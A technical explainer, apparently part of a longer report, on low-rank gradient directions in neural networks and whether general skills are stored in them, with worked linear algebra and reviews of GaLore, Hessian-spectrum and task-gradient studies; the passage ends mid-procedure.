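# Shared low-rank gradient directions and how neural networks store general skills

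## Gradients, rank and the question of where skills are stored

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the network's outputs closer to the wanted ones. A language model with billions of weights can be changed in billions of independent directions, but researchers have repeatedly found that much of the training signal lies along a small number of directions in the space of weights. Different tasks, and even separately trained models, often appear to share these directions.

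This raises the question of whether a network's general skill is stored in those few directions. The answer matters for AI safety because much safety work tries to change one behaviour, or remove one body of dangerous knowledge, while leaving the rest of the model intact. If general skill were stored in a few known directions, engineers could avoid changing them. The evidence comes from several kinds of experiment that measure different things, and telling them apart takes a little linear algebra.

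### Weights, gradients and training steps

Write all the weights of a network, *p* of them, in one long list θ. The list is a point in a *p*-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. The loss L(θ) is a single number for how badly the network does on some data. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that really came next. The gradient *g* is the vector saying how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It points towards the steepest increase, so a training step moves against it:

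θ ← θ − η*g*

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. To a first approximation, the step lowers the loss by η‖*g*‖², the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, which is one reason so many measures in this field use squared lengths. In practice, training estimates *g* from a small random batch of examples, so each estimate is noisy.

A weight direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights, such as raising one by 0.2 and lowering another by 0.1. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions.

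Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients. The resulting update need not lie along the gradient, so a finding about gradients may not hold for updates. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to a model under plain gradient descent and under Adam, and the two sets of values correlated at only about 0.06.

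### Why similar inputs push the same weights

Most weights sit in matrices. A matrix W takes in a vector *a*, the input activation, which holds the numbers that earlier layers computed for the current token, and puts out W*a*. After the prediction, a backward pass works from the loss back through the layers and computes how the loss would change with each output of W. Call that vector δ, the output gradient. The gradient for the single weight that links input *j* to output *i* is then δᵢ times *a*ⱼ: the weight matters only so far as its input was active and its output affected the loss. For the whole matrix these products form a grid, the outer product δ*a*ᵀ. A text has many tokens, and their contributions add up:

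G = δ₁*a*₁ᵀ + δ₂*a*₂ᵀ + … + δₙ*a*ₙᵀ

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) derived this form for language models in *Backward Lens* and showed that it limits the gradient's rank, the number of independent directions it contains. All the rows of one outer product are multiples of the same vector, so each token adds at most one direction, and the gradient from *n* tokens has rank at most *n*. A 30-token sentence therefore gives a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix a gradient of rank 30 at most. Some of the low rank that people report is due to this limit alone. In a training batch with many thousands of tokens, the limit no longer applies, and any remaining concentration must come from similarities among the tokens.

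How resemblance enters is easy to see. Ding and colleagues make use of an identity for the dot product of two such gradients:

(δ₁*a*₁ᵀ) · (δ₂*a*₂ᵀ) = (δ₁ · δ₂) × (*a*₁ · *a*₂)

The squared size of an outer product is also the product of the two squared lengths, as *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) notes for the output layer. So the cosine between two tokens' gradients (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is the cosine between their inputs times the cosine between their output gradients. If the inputs have a cosine of 0.8 and the output gradients have a cosine of 0.5, the cosine between the tokens' gradients is 0.4. Tokens with similar inputs therefore change the matrix in overlapping directions unless their output gradients are close to perpendicular.

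Every row of G is also a combination of the input activations, so the rows lie in the space those activations span. *AGZO* (2026) reports that this space is effectively low-dimensional in language models, with most of the activations' energy along a few directions. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, observed the same pattern throughout the training of a small GPT-style model and proved versions of it for several kinds of network at random initialisation.

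Gradient directions shared by many tasks may thus reflect only inputs that look alike. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* by posing the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, four lettered options or a structured data record. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same class of format had a cosine similarity near 0.4, after a correction for noise in single examples. Gradients from the same benchmark in two different classes of format had a similarity near 0.0. The test covered only five question-answering benchmarks, and gradients on ordinary running text might behave differently. Still, researchers need to rule out shared form before they interpret a shared gradient direction as a shared skill.

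### Singular values, rank and the choice of measure

Singular value decomposition, or SVD, rewrites any matrix as a sum of outer products that do not overlap with one another:

G = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

The *u* vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the *v* vectors. The numbers σ, the singular values, are positive or zero and are ordered from largest to smallest. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero. In real gradients, noise keeps almost all of them above zero, so "low-rank" nearly always has the looser meaning that a few singular values are much larger than the others.

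The top direction's share of a gradient depends on whether we add up the singular values or their squares. Suppose that three tokens all have the input (1, 0) and the output gradient (1, 0), while a fourth has the input (0, 1) and the output gradient (0, 1). The four outer products add up to a diagonal matrix with singular values 3 and 1. The top direction accounts for 90% of the sum of squares but 75% of the plain sum. A long tail of small values widens this gap. With one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, the top direction accounts for half of the sum of squares but only about 9% of the plain sum.

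In the small example, the dominant direction is just what the three similar tokens have in common. It is not inherently more valuable than the fourth token's direction, and deleting the dominant direction would leave everything the fourth token contributed intact.

Real gradients look more like the example with the tail. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) examined the gradients of single weight matrices in two open language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. Between a few and about 20 directions held half of the squared mass, while the top 128 held only 46–68% of the summed singular values. Thomas also computed the top 128 directions for the smaller model from each half of one batch, at the same training step. Only about 39 of the 128 matched. Claims about "the top 128 directions" may therefore largely reflect which examples were in the batch.

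Davis and Drusvyatskiy use what they call nuclear rank, the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. For the matrix with singular values 3 and 1, it is 16/10 = 1.6. They found large nuclear ranks in the gradients of their GPT-style model, even while the activations stayed concentrated. *AGZO* plots how fast the singular values fall off and calls such gradients effectively low-rank. The two descriptions can both be right about the same matrix. Squared mass is the natural choice for plain gradient descent, since the first-order drop in loss is proportional to it. Nuclear rank matters more for newer optimizers such as Muon, which even out the singular values before the step and so give the tail much more weight.

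### Projection, energy and curvature

Projection splits a vector into the part inside a subspace and the part outside it. If the columns of a matrix U are *k* perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection matrix is P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector *x* by Uᵀ gives how far *x* extends along each column, and multiplying the result by U adds up the columns in those amounts. So P*x* is the part of *x* inside the subspace, and *x* − P*x* is the rest. Experiments use P*g*, where *g* is the gradient, to confine training to the subspace, and *g* − P*g* to exclude the subspace from training.

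The energy fraction is the share of a vector's squared length that remains after projection onto a subspace, ‖P*x*‖²/‖*x*‖². For the vector (3, 4) and the subspace spanned by the first axis, it is 9/25, or 36%. Some papers report the ratio without squaring, which makes concentration look stronger because 90% of the energy corresponds to about 95% of the length. A random vector in *d* dimensions keeps *k*/*d* of its energy on average when projected onto a *k*-dimensional subspace, so a large enough subspace can capture much of a vector's energy even when the two are unrelated. For this reason, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared the subspaces they were testing with random subspaces of the same size.

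*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) roughly treats the energy fraction as the share of learning that takes place in a subspace. It argues that if the gradient lies almost wholly in a subspace, and the linear approximation holds, then a step along the projected gradient should lower the loss almost as much as the full step. Curvature can make that approximation fail, so the energy fraction may not match the share of learning.

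Curvature is how sharply the loss bends along a direction, and the Hessian is the matrix that records it for all directions. Suppose the loss is ½(100*x*² + *y*²), which forms a long, narrow valley along the *y* axis. At *x* = 0.1, *y* = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its energy is in the *x* direction, across the valley. But *x* and *y* each contribute half of the loss, so moving only across the valley can remove at most half of it.

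The dominant subspace consists of the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. In a classification task, there are usually as many of these directions as there are classes. The bulk subspace consists of all directions perpendicular to them. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that after a short period of training, the gradients of image classifiers lie mostly in the dominant subspace. Experiments have to test whether the valley picture fits real networks.

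For a model with a billion weights, the full Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers approximate it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) estimates the curvature of each weight matrix from two much smaller tables, one for how its input activations vary together and one for how its output gradients do. Each resulting weight direction is again an outer product of two patterns, one from each table. Estimated curvature is highest in directions that combine a common input pattern with a common output-gradient pattern. How often patterns occur across the data affects curvature for the same reason that it affects the size of gradients.

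### Subspace overlap and its chance level

To ask whether two tasks use the same directions, researchers compare subspaces. Take *r* perpendicular directions for each task, as the columns of U₁ and U₂, and compute

overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / *r*

where the squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. This is the average share of each direction's squared length that lies inside the other subspace. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Random ones score *r*/*d* on average, where *d* is the dimension of the surrounding space, because a random direction has that share of its squared length in any fixed *r*-dimensional subspace. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space thus overlap by 16/4,096, or about 0.4%.

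An overlap of 5% would look negligible but be about 13 times what chance gives. With 1,024 directions in the same space, chance alone produces 25%, so an overlap can look large without exceeding chance. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure and notes that earlier work reported overlap between tasks without a chance baseline. Overlap figures are hard to interpret without one.

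The chance level also depends on the definition. Ponkshe and colleagues let the two subspaces differ in size and divide by the smaller number of directions, so chance is the larger number divided by *d*. *GCPO* (2026) counts any part of an update that lies along the chosen directions on either the input or the output side of a matrix. Under this definition, chance for 16 directions in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix roughly doubles to 0.8%, and for 1,024 directions it is 44%.

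Like geometry, shared random starting values can inflate overlap, and they made training runs more alike in the distillation experiments of Kim and colleagues. Their main comparison therefore divides the overlap between runs with different teachers by the overlap between runs that differ only in their data. The overlap measure is also limited because it weighs every direction in the subspace equally, however small its singular value.

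### Fine-tuning, forgetting and what counts as general skill

Pretraining is a language model's first training, on a very broad body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a change of small fixed rank, often around 16, for each chosen matrix. Because LoRA imposes the low rank, we can't infer from a LoRA update whether unconstrained training would also produce a low-rank change. However, whether LoRA succeeds on a task is some evidence of how many directions the task needs.

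Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats part of the loss of ability from safety training as forgetting that occurs because the new gradients overlap with directions that support older abilities.

"General skill" here means performance across broad text and benchmarks outside the data being trained on or removed. When editing a model, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on 128 Wikipedia passages have moved from the original's, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The definition concerns behaviour and leaves open where in the weights that behaviour comes from. Its weakness is that it averages over skills, so a model could lose most of its arithmetic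 ability and still have a respectable mean score.

### Directions in weights and directions in activations

Much of the literature uses the term "direction" without specifying the space. An activation is the vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, that the network computes for one token, and it changes with every input. A direction in activation space is a pattern that may be present or absent while the model runs, whereas a direction in weight space is a lasting change to the model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that capabilities correspond to directions in activation space, and elicits step-by-step reasoning by shifting a model's activations along one of them, without training.

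The outer product connects directions in weight space to directions in activation space. Adding the change *uv*ᵀ to a weight matrix adds *u* × (*v* · *a*) to its output, where *a* is the input activation. The added output is the pattern *u*, scaled by how much of the pattern *v* is present in the input, so one such weight direction pairs two activation directions. Evidence about activations is evidence about weights only through this pairing. Ponkshe and colleagues, for example, test the two spaces in separate experiments.

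### Five claims that often run together

The idea that general skill lies in a few dominant directions bundles up at least five claims:

1. Gradient energy concentrates in a few directions.
2. Training in a few directions is enough to learn.
3. A model's existing general performance depends on those directions.
4. Different tasks, and different models, share them.
5. Training or editing can change one skill without touching the others.

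Authors easily move from one of these claims to another. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the concentration of gradients, then suggested that learning may happen in a tiny subspace. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning works in few dimensions to motivate treating the span of gradients on a few small reference datasets as the "general-capability subspace" and keeping safety training out of it. They present this as a local approximation, and it may well be useful in practice. But evidence that a new task needs few directions cannot show that old abilities depend on any particular few directions.

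Measurements of gradients during training mainly show how concentrated the gradients are in a few directions. Testing whether a few directions are enough for learning requires training runs that discard part of the gradient or adjust only a handful of parameters. The choice of which directions to keep matters in these experiments, because if training works in a randomly chosen subspace, the dominant directions are not especially important for learning.

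To find out what a trained model's performance depends on, researchers have to intervene on the model by deleting weight directions, as Merullo and colleagues do, and measuring which abilities suffer. Studies of forgetting offer a second test. If older abilities depend on certain directions, training that avoids those directions should do less harm to those abilities.

Finding out whether directions are shared requires comparing tasks and models. The largest such comparison, *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 1,200 models and reports that models of the same architecture vary along a small common set of weight directions. *SCALPEL* (2026) treats each capability as a low-rank subspace of the weights, and finds that the LoRA weights for related tasks cluster together. Related tasks tend to be worded similarly, so the answer-format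 result applies to these clusters too. Even if many models share the same directions, the general skills of any one model could still not depend on them.

Safety work depends on the last claim, which is independent of the other four. Two skills could each spread over thousands of directions and still be separable, or be confined to the same ten and be inseparable. The evidence comes from attempts to separate skills. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the weight directions most affected by safety training amplify useful and harmful fine-tuning alike. Sondej and colleagues, working on the removal of hazardous knowledge, report that damping the dominant gradient directions before each edit spares general performance and makes the removal harder to undo. Ponkshe's team was looking for a subspace used only for safety, while Sondej's team needed only a place to edit that other skills use less, which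 is a much weaker requirement.

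## Measurements of gradients during training

### The dominant subspace in image classifiers

By 2018, Levent Sagun and others had found that the Hessian of a trained classifier's loss has about one large eigenvalue (the curvature along one of its main directions) per class and many close to zero. Gur-Ari and colleagues computed the subspace spanned by the Hessian's top eigenvectors at successive points in training and measured the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lay inside it. They used the gradient over the whole training set, which avoided noise from small batches. The Lanczos method finds the top eigenvectors from products of the Hessian with a vector, without writing out the full matrix, and each product takes only one more backward pass.

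The main networks were a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and two convolutional networks, a small one and the standard ResNet-18. The convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In all three networks, the fraction of the gradient's energy in the directions of highest curvature started low and rose close to 1 early in training. In the digit network, the top 20 directions held 20% of the energy before training and 94% after 50 steps, when the top ten held 93% and the next ten held 1%.

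For a wider range of settings they used a proxy that takes less computation, the cosine between *g* and H*g*. Multiplying by the Hessian scales each component of the gradient in proportion to its curvature, so a gradient already in the dominant subspace roughly keeps its direction, while one mostly in the bulk changes direction more. If the bulk were perfectly flat, the energy fraction would be at least the square of this cosine.

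| Setting | Cosine between *g* and H*g* |
|---|---|
| Small regression task (a sine curve) | 0.99 |
| Digit networks with various step sizes, batch sizes and activations | 0.96–0.97 |
| Convolutional network with dropout, batch normalisation and an extra layer | 0.93 |
| Convolutional network trained with Adam | 0.89 |
| Digit network with random labels | 0.86 |
| Convolutional network with random labels | 0.86 |

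A network trained on random labels can only memorise which label goes with which image, and this doesn't help it on new images. Yet the cosine is still 0.86, which would put at least 74% of the gradient's energy in the dominant subspace. The Hessian of the digit network also kept ten large eigenvalues under random labels, but only two when Gur-Ari's team relabelled the digits as even or odd. So the number of dominant directions depends on the labelling scheme, and the gradient concentrates in a few directions whether or not there is a general skill to learn.

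The team also used the overlap measure from the previous section to compare the dominant subspace at different times. After roughly the first 100 steps, the subspace overlapped substantially with its later versions, even much later in training. The subspace spanned by the next ten directions lost its overlap quickly. When the researchers varied the size of the subspace in ten-class tasks, its persistence stayed about level up to nine dimensions and fell steadily from ten onwards. But individual directions inside the subspace sometimes rotated quickly, so the subspace persists only as a whole, and it would be a mistake to attach a fixed meaning to any one of its ten directions.

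### Why the number of classes appears

Gur-Ari and colleagues offered a small model that can be solved by hand. Take two classes whose inputs cluster tightly around two perpendicular points, μ₁ and μ₂, and a linear classifier with one weight vector per class, θ₁ and θ₂. When the clusters shrink to points, the loss is

L = ½ log(1 + e⁻ᵃ) + ½ log(1 + e⁻ᵇ), with *a* = (θ₁ − θ₂) · μ₁ and *b* = (θ₂ − θ₁) · μ₂

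With 1,000-dimensional inputs, the classifier has 2,000 weights, but the loss depends on them only through the two numbers *a* and *b*. The loss is exactly flat along the other 1,998 directions, so the gradient has no component along them and always lies in a two-dimensional subspace. In simulations with a little spread around the two points, the bulk gained small curvatures and the gradient still moved into the dominant subspace. The team presented the model as an illustration rather than an explanation of deep networks.

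*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) explains the large Hessian eigenvalues in real networks. A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. For each training image and each logit, a vector describes how that logit changes with the weights. Papyan showed that the part of the Hessian responsible for the large eigenvalues is an average of outer products of these vectors, after some centring and weighting by the predicted probabilities. Because the average is taken around zero instead of around the vectors' mean, anything the vectors have in common adds up, and images of the same class have a lot in common. Papyan averaged the vectors within each class, over its images and over the logits of the wrong classes, to get one mean vector per class. With ten classes, the ten mean vectors can produce at most ten large eigenvalues,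 and the eigenvalues computed from these means came very close to the ones measured directly.

Papyan trained three kinds of network on three datasets with 20 training-set sizes and 100 learning rates, 18,000 runs in all, and added two larger networks trained on ImageNet. In the ImageNet networks, the vectors grouped by logit at first, then by true class from around epoch 10 in one network and epoch 18 in the other. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) had already confirmed the split between bulk and outliers in full-sized networks, and *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) describes a second tier of outliers. With C classes, there are C − 1 large outliers and about C(C − 1) smaller ones, so a ten-class task has 9 large and about 90 smaller ones.

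On this account, the dominant directions are those that change the network's scores for a whole class at once. They are dominant because many examples share them, like the three identical tokens in the earlier worked example. Differences between individual images of cats contribute to the bulk. This link between directions and classes also makes the finding hard to apply to language models. Predicting the next token is a classification task with one class per token in the vocabulary, and some tokens are far more common than others. The Pythia models have a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so the rule of one direction per class no longer gives a small number.

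### GaLore and the slowly moving subspace

Interest in low-rank gradients of language models came largely from a shortage of memory. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, so its records take up twice as much memory as the weights themselves. *GaLore* (2024) introduced a way to shrink them. For each weight matrix, the method:

1. computes the singular value decomposition of the current gradient G and keeps the top *r* output-side directions as the columns of a matrix U;
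2. replaces each gradient by the much smaller matrix UᵀG and runs Adam on that;
3. multiplies Adam's result by U to get a full-sized weight change;
4. computes a new U after a set number of steps, commonly 50 to 200.

The memory formula in *GaLore 2* (2025) implies that a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with *r* = 128 needs about 1.6 million stored numbers for the averages and the projection, compared with 33.6 million for ordinary Adam.

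GaLore's "subspace" is much larger than the dominant subspace in Gur-Ari's study, which has ten dimensions for the whole network. Each of GaLore's 128 output-side directions can pair with any input pattern, so the method can make 128 × 4,096, or about 524,000, independent changes to that one matrix.

Running averages are useful only if they describe the same directions from one step to the next, so the design works best if the subspace moves slowly. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) states the assumption that gradients approximately lie in a slowly changing low-rank subspace, and cites proofs for deep linear networks and a restricted class of nonlinear ones. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to compress the traffic between machines that train one model over ordinary internet connections. It shows that the effective rank of a 2-billion-parameter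 model's weight matrices fell during training, but the rank of the weights is a different quantity from the rank of the gradients. *GaLore 2* lists the mechanics of subspace updates among the open questions.

### How much of the subspace is real

Thomas used the split-batch comparison from the previous section to test GaLore's assumption. The distance measure is 0 when two subspaces coincide and 1 when they are perpendicular. In Pythia-160M with *r* = 128, the subspaces before and after a full refresh interval were 0.742 apart. Two subspaces computed at the same step, from separate halves of a batch, were 0.725 apart, so almost all of the apparent movement came from the choice of examples. Thomas repeated the same-step test on five checkpoints from the model's training run and got distances between 0.65 and 0.71.

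This happens because, near rank 128, each singular value is only about 0.5% larger than the next. There is no natural cutoff, so a slight change in the sample decides which directions fall above it. Thomas ran the same-step test on eleven models: seven sizes of Pythia, GPT-2-large, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3-8B and a vision model. The ten language models scored between 0.67 and 0.83, and the vision model scored 0.53. All eleven had been trained with ordinary Adam, so GaLore could not have caused the result.

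The count of about 39 reproducible directions out of 128 needs a correction for chance. Thomas's count is the overlap between the two subspaces multiplied by 128. Pythia-160M's matrices are 768 wide on their smaller side, so chance alone gives an overlap of 128/768, or a count of 21. More than half of the 39 is therefore what unrelated subspaces would produce. The correction changes how the count depends on model size:

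| Model | Width | Count (of 128) | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 33 | 16 | 17 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 25 | 6 | 19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 21 | 4 | 17 |

The count for Pythia-160M is 38 here because this series used smaller batches. After subtracting the chance level, the reproducible core stays at 17 to 19 directions per matrix across a hundredfold increase in parameters, so it hardly shrinks as models grow, contrary to Thomas's conclusion. This fits well with the finding that between a few and 20 directions hold half of the gradient's squared mass. The subtraction is rough because it ignores that shared directions leave less room for random ones, but a finer correction would not restore most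 of the decline.

There does seem to be a small stable core, but Thomas's averaging experiment is evidence that the directions outside it are not all noise. If the smaller singular values were pure sampling noise, averaging N gradients would shrink them in proportion to N^(−1/2), or by a factor of 8 for N = 64. Thomas found that they shrank roughly as N^(−1/4), by a factor of between 2.5 and 4, so something in the tail is common to different batches. Shuffling the documents to break up correlations within each one removed only a minor part of the effect. The tail therefore carries real training signal, divided among a great many directions that are each too weak to identify reliably. Thomas also trained Pythia-1B in smaller subspaces and reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) of 29.8 at rank 64 and 27.9 at rank 128. Both ranks are well above that of the reproducible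 core, so the improvement also suggests that directions outside the core carry signal, although Thomas did only one run at each rank.

### How much energy the top directions hold

In *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training*, Rajabi, Nonta and Rambhatla (2025) measured how much of the gradient a low-rank subspace captures while a Llama-1B model trains on web text. At rank 256, the share was 40–50%. At rank 512, it began above 50% and fell early in training, and at rank 1,024 it levelled off at 70–80%. These shares are ratios of lengths, so they must be squared to match the energy fraction used in this report, which gives about 16–25% at rank 256 and 49–64% at rank 1,024.

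Those figures are close to chance. The usual 24-layer Llama-1B design has matrices whose smaller dimension is 2,048, so a random subspace of rank 256 would hold 12.5% of the energy and one of rank 1,024 would hold 50%. The result agrees with a separate analysis by Rajabi and colleagues, who found that small changes to the subspace barely affected how well it captured the gradient and argue that almost any subspace should do about as well as a carefully chosen one.

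Thomas got very different numbers: in Pythia-1B, the rank-128 subspace held 67–73% of the squared gradient throughout training. Differences in how the fraction was reported can't explain a gap this large. The two teams used different models, data and training settings, and the age of the subspace probably matters too. If most of the directions come from sampling, directions fitted to one batch capture that batch's gradient much better than a later one. Reports also conflict about depth. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* says low-rank structure is more pronounced in deeper layers, while Rajabi's team found that gradients were less concentrated there. There is no settled figure for how concentrated gradients are in language models.

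### A theory for networks with few outputs

Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, proved that low-rank training does occur in some nonlinear networks. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain stack of weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them.) The reason is easiest to see with the nonlinear function left out. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁X from the inputs X, and under squared loss the gradient for the first layer is

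G₁ = W₂ᵀ E Xᵀ

where E holds the errors, with one row for each of the network's K outputs. All information about the errors has to pass through those K rows, so G₁ has rank K at most, however wide the layer. A smooth activation function is nearly linear close to zero, so a network with small starting weights behaves almost like the linear one, and the remaining singular values of its first gradient are small. An activation with a kink at zero, such as the widely used ReLU, doesn't have this property.

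The theorem identifies a subspace of dimension 2K on each side of the first weight matrix and bounds how much the rest of the matrix can change at each step. The starting weights and the first gradient determine this subspace. In the team's experiments, almost all the change to the matrix happened inside this subspace. The pattern also held in four-layer networks and with other losses and optimizers, though less strongly with Adam and Muon.

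The proof assumes two layers with the second one frozen, squared loss, smooth activations, whitened inputs (uncorrelated and of equal variance) and fewer than half as many outputs as input dimensions. A language model does not meet the last condition. Pythia-160M has about 50,000 outputs and a width of 768, so the limit of rank K rules out no directions. Xu and colleagues have explained why the narrow output of a small classifier forces its gradients to be low-rank. Any concentration in language models must have another cause, such as the similarity between inputs discussed earlier.

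### Gradients from different tasks

None of these measurements compares one skill with another. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), an early attempt to do so, proposes that a language model's abilities divide into discrete units. It looks for them by computing the gradient for single tokens and clustering tokens whose gradients point in similar directions. The reasoning is that two tokens' gradients should not overlap if the model uses different parts of itself to predict them. The method assumes that each token draws on exactly one skill, which the paper calls likely unrealistic. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) looks at how each token's loss changes over training and splits that change among a set of weight directions. Clustering tokens by their plain loss curves found only one skill, the rather simple one of continuing a noun made up of several tokens.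 Clustering by the split curves found that skill and others, including some that improved abruptly while the token's overall loss fell smoothly. A single loss curve can therefore hide several skills learned at different times along different directions.

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, logic and code, and measured the cosine between the gradients of different tasks. The cosine was around 0.1 in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given answers, and around 0.001 in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones.

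A cosine of 0.1 means that only 1% of one gradient's squared length lies along the other. This is far above chance, because two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003. Supervised gradients of different tasks thus share a small component that chance does not explain.

The reinforcement-learning method, called GRPO, helps to identify that component. For each question the model writes a group of answers. Each answer *k* gets an advantage A*ₖ*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. If S*ₖ* is the gradient of the log-probability of answer *k*, the gradient for the question is the average of A*ₖ*S*ₖ*. The advantages add up to zero, so subtracting the group's mean S̄ from every S*ₖ* changes nothing:

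Σ A*ₖ* S*ₖ* = Σ A*ₖ* (S*ₖ* − S̄)

With one right and one wrong answer, for example, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the gradient is half the difference between S₁ and S₂. Anything the answers have in common cancels out. Much of this is presumably layout, tone and the general manner of a worked solution. In supervised fine-tuning, these shared features do not cancel. If the shared component concerns form, that would fit the finding of Kim's team that gradients from different benchmarks look alike when the answer format is the same, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

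Zhu's team derives a theoretical bound that limits the dot product of two tasks' gradients by the size of the differences S*ₖ* − S̄. This bound doesn't show that the gradients are nearly perpendicular, because small vectors have a small dot product whatever their directions. For that, the team relies on the tendency of independent vectors in high dimensions to be nearly perpendicular. Noise also pulls a measured cosine towards zero, and gradients in reinforcement learning tend to be noisy.

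The model's scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that shared gradient directions store shared skills. Reinforcement learning on one task raised accuracy on the other three by 2.3 percentage points on average. Training on mathematics alone raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%. To a first approximation, a step along one task's gradient leaves another task's loss unchanged if the two gradients are perpendicular, so the cosine did not predict this transfer. Supervised fine-tuning had the larger overlap, but it lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 5.1 points on average. Its weight changes were also more than 200 times as large as those from reinforcement learning, which could by itself explain much of the drop.

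Two other comparisons give conflicting evidence about how much tasks share gradient directions. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) examines groups of parameters that several of 15 tasks activate, and counts how many tasks give each group a positive or negative gradient. Most groups received the same sign from all the tasks that used them, which the paper interprets as tasks reusing the same basic abilities. However, the signs don't show how large the gradients are, and tasks could also agree in sign because their answer formats are similar. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) compares the gradient of general text with that of a rare task inserted into the training data. The cosine was about 0.10 in a 20-million-parameter model, with large swings between batches, and close to zero in a 1-billion-parameter model. This comparison covers only the first-layer neurons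 with the largest gradients. If the pattern holds more widely, a new task's gradient overlaps less with that of general text in larger models, so results from small models may overstate the sharing in large ones.

All of these studies measure cosines between gradients, but two tasks can have a cosine of zero and still use exactly the same subspace. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet both lie in the same two-dimensional subspace and change the same two weights. To rule out a shared subspace, a study would need to build a subspace from many gradients for each task and compare the overlap between tasks with the overlap expected by chance.

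### Why a gradient does not locate a skill

Suppose a model with a single weight *w* has to compute 2*x*, and training has brought *w* to exactly 2. The gradient is now zero, so measuring it would not identify *w* as important, even though setting *w* to zero would destroy the model's ability.

At each token, the gradient of a language model's loss with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, that token's entry is −0.01. If the probability is 0.1, the entry is −0.9, and its square is 8,100 times as large. What the model already does well, including most of its grammar and common facts, therefore contributes very little to the gradient. Gradient energy mainly reflects what the model still gets wrong, weighted by how many examples in the batch push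 the weights the same way.

Curvature does better in the one-weight example, since the loss rises on both sides of *w* = 2. But high curvature only means that a small change along a direction would raise the loss a lot at the model's current weights. In classifiers trained on random labels, high-curvature directions support only memorised answers.

A direction can hold a large share of the gradient energy without being useful for learning, as the valley example showed. In training experiments on real networks, steps confined to the dominant directions barely reduced the loss.

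## Experiments that train with part of the gradient removed

### Dominant-only and bulk-only training

If nearly all of the gradient lies in the dominant subspace, then by the argument of Gur-Ari and colleagues a network should learn about as well from that part alone. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tried this on three small networks. A fully connected network learned 5,000 of the MNIST digits, a convolutional network learned 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and a two-layer transformer (the design behind language models) learned to label 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The dominant subspace had ten dimensions for the image tasks and two for the reviews, one per class. The procedure was:

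1. Train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which means plain gradient descent on small random batches, here of 50 examples. Keep a running average of the share of the full gradient's length that lies in the dominant subspace.
2. When the average passes 0.95 (about 90% of the energy), switch to a modified update.
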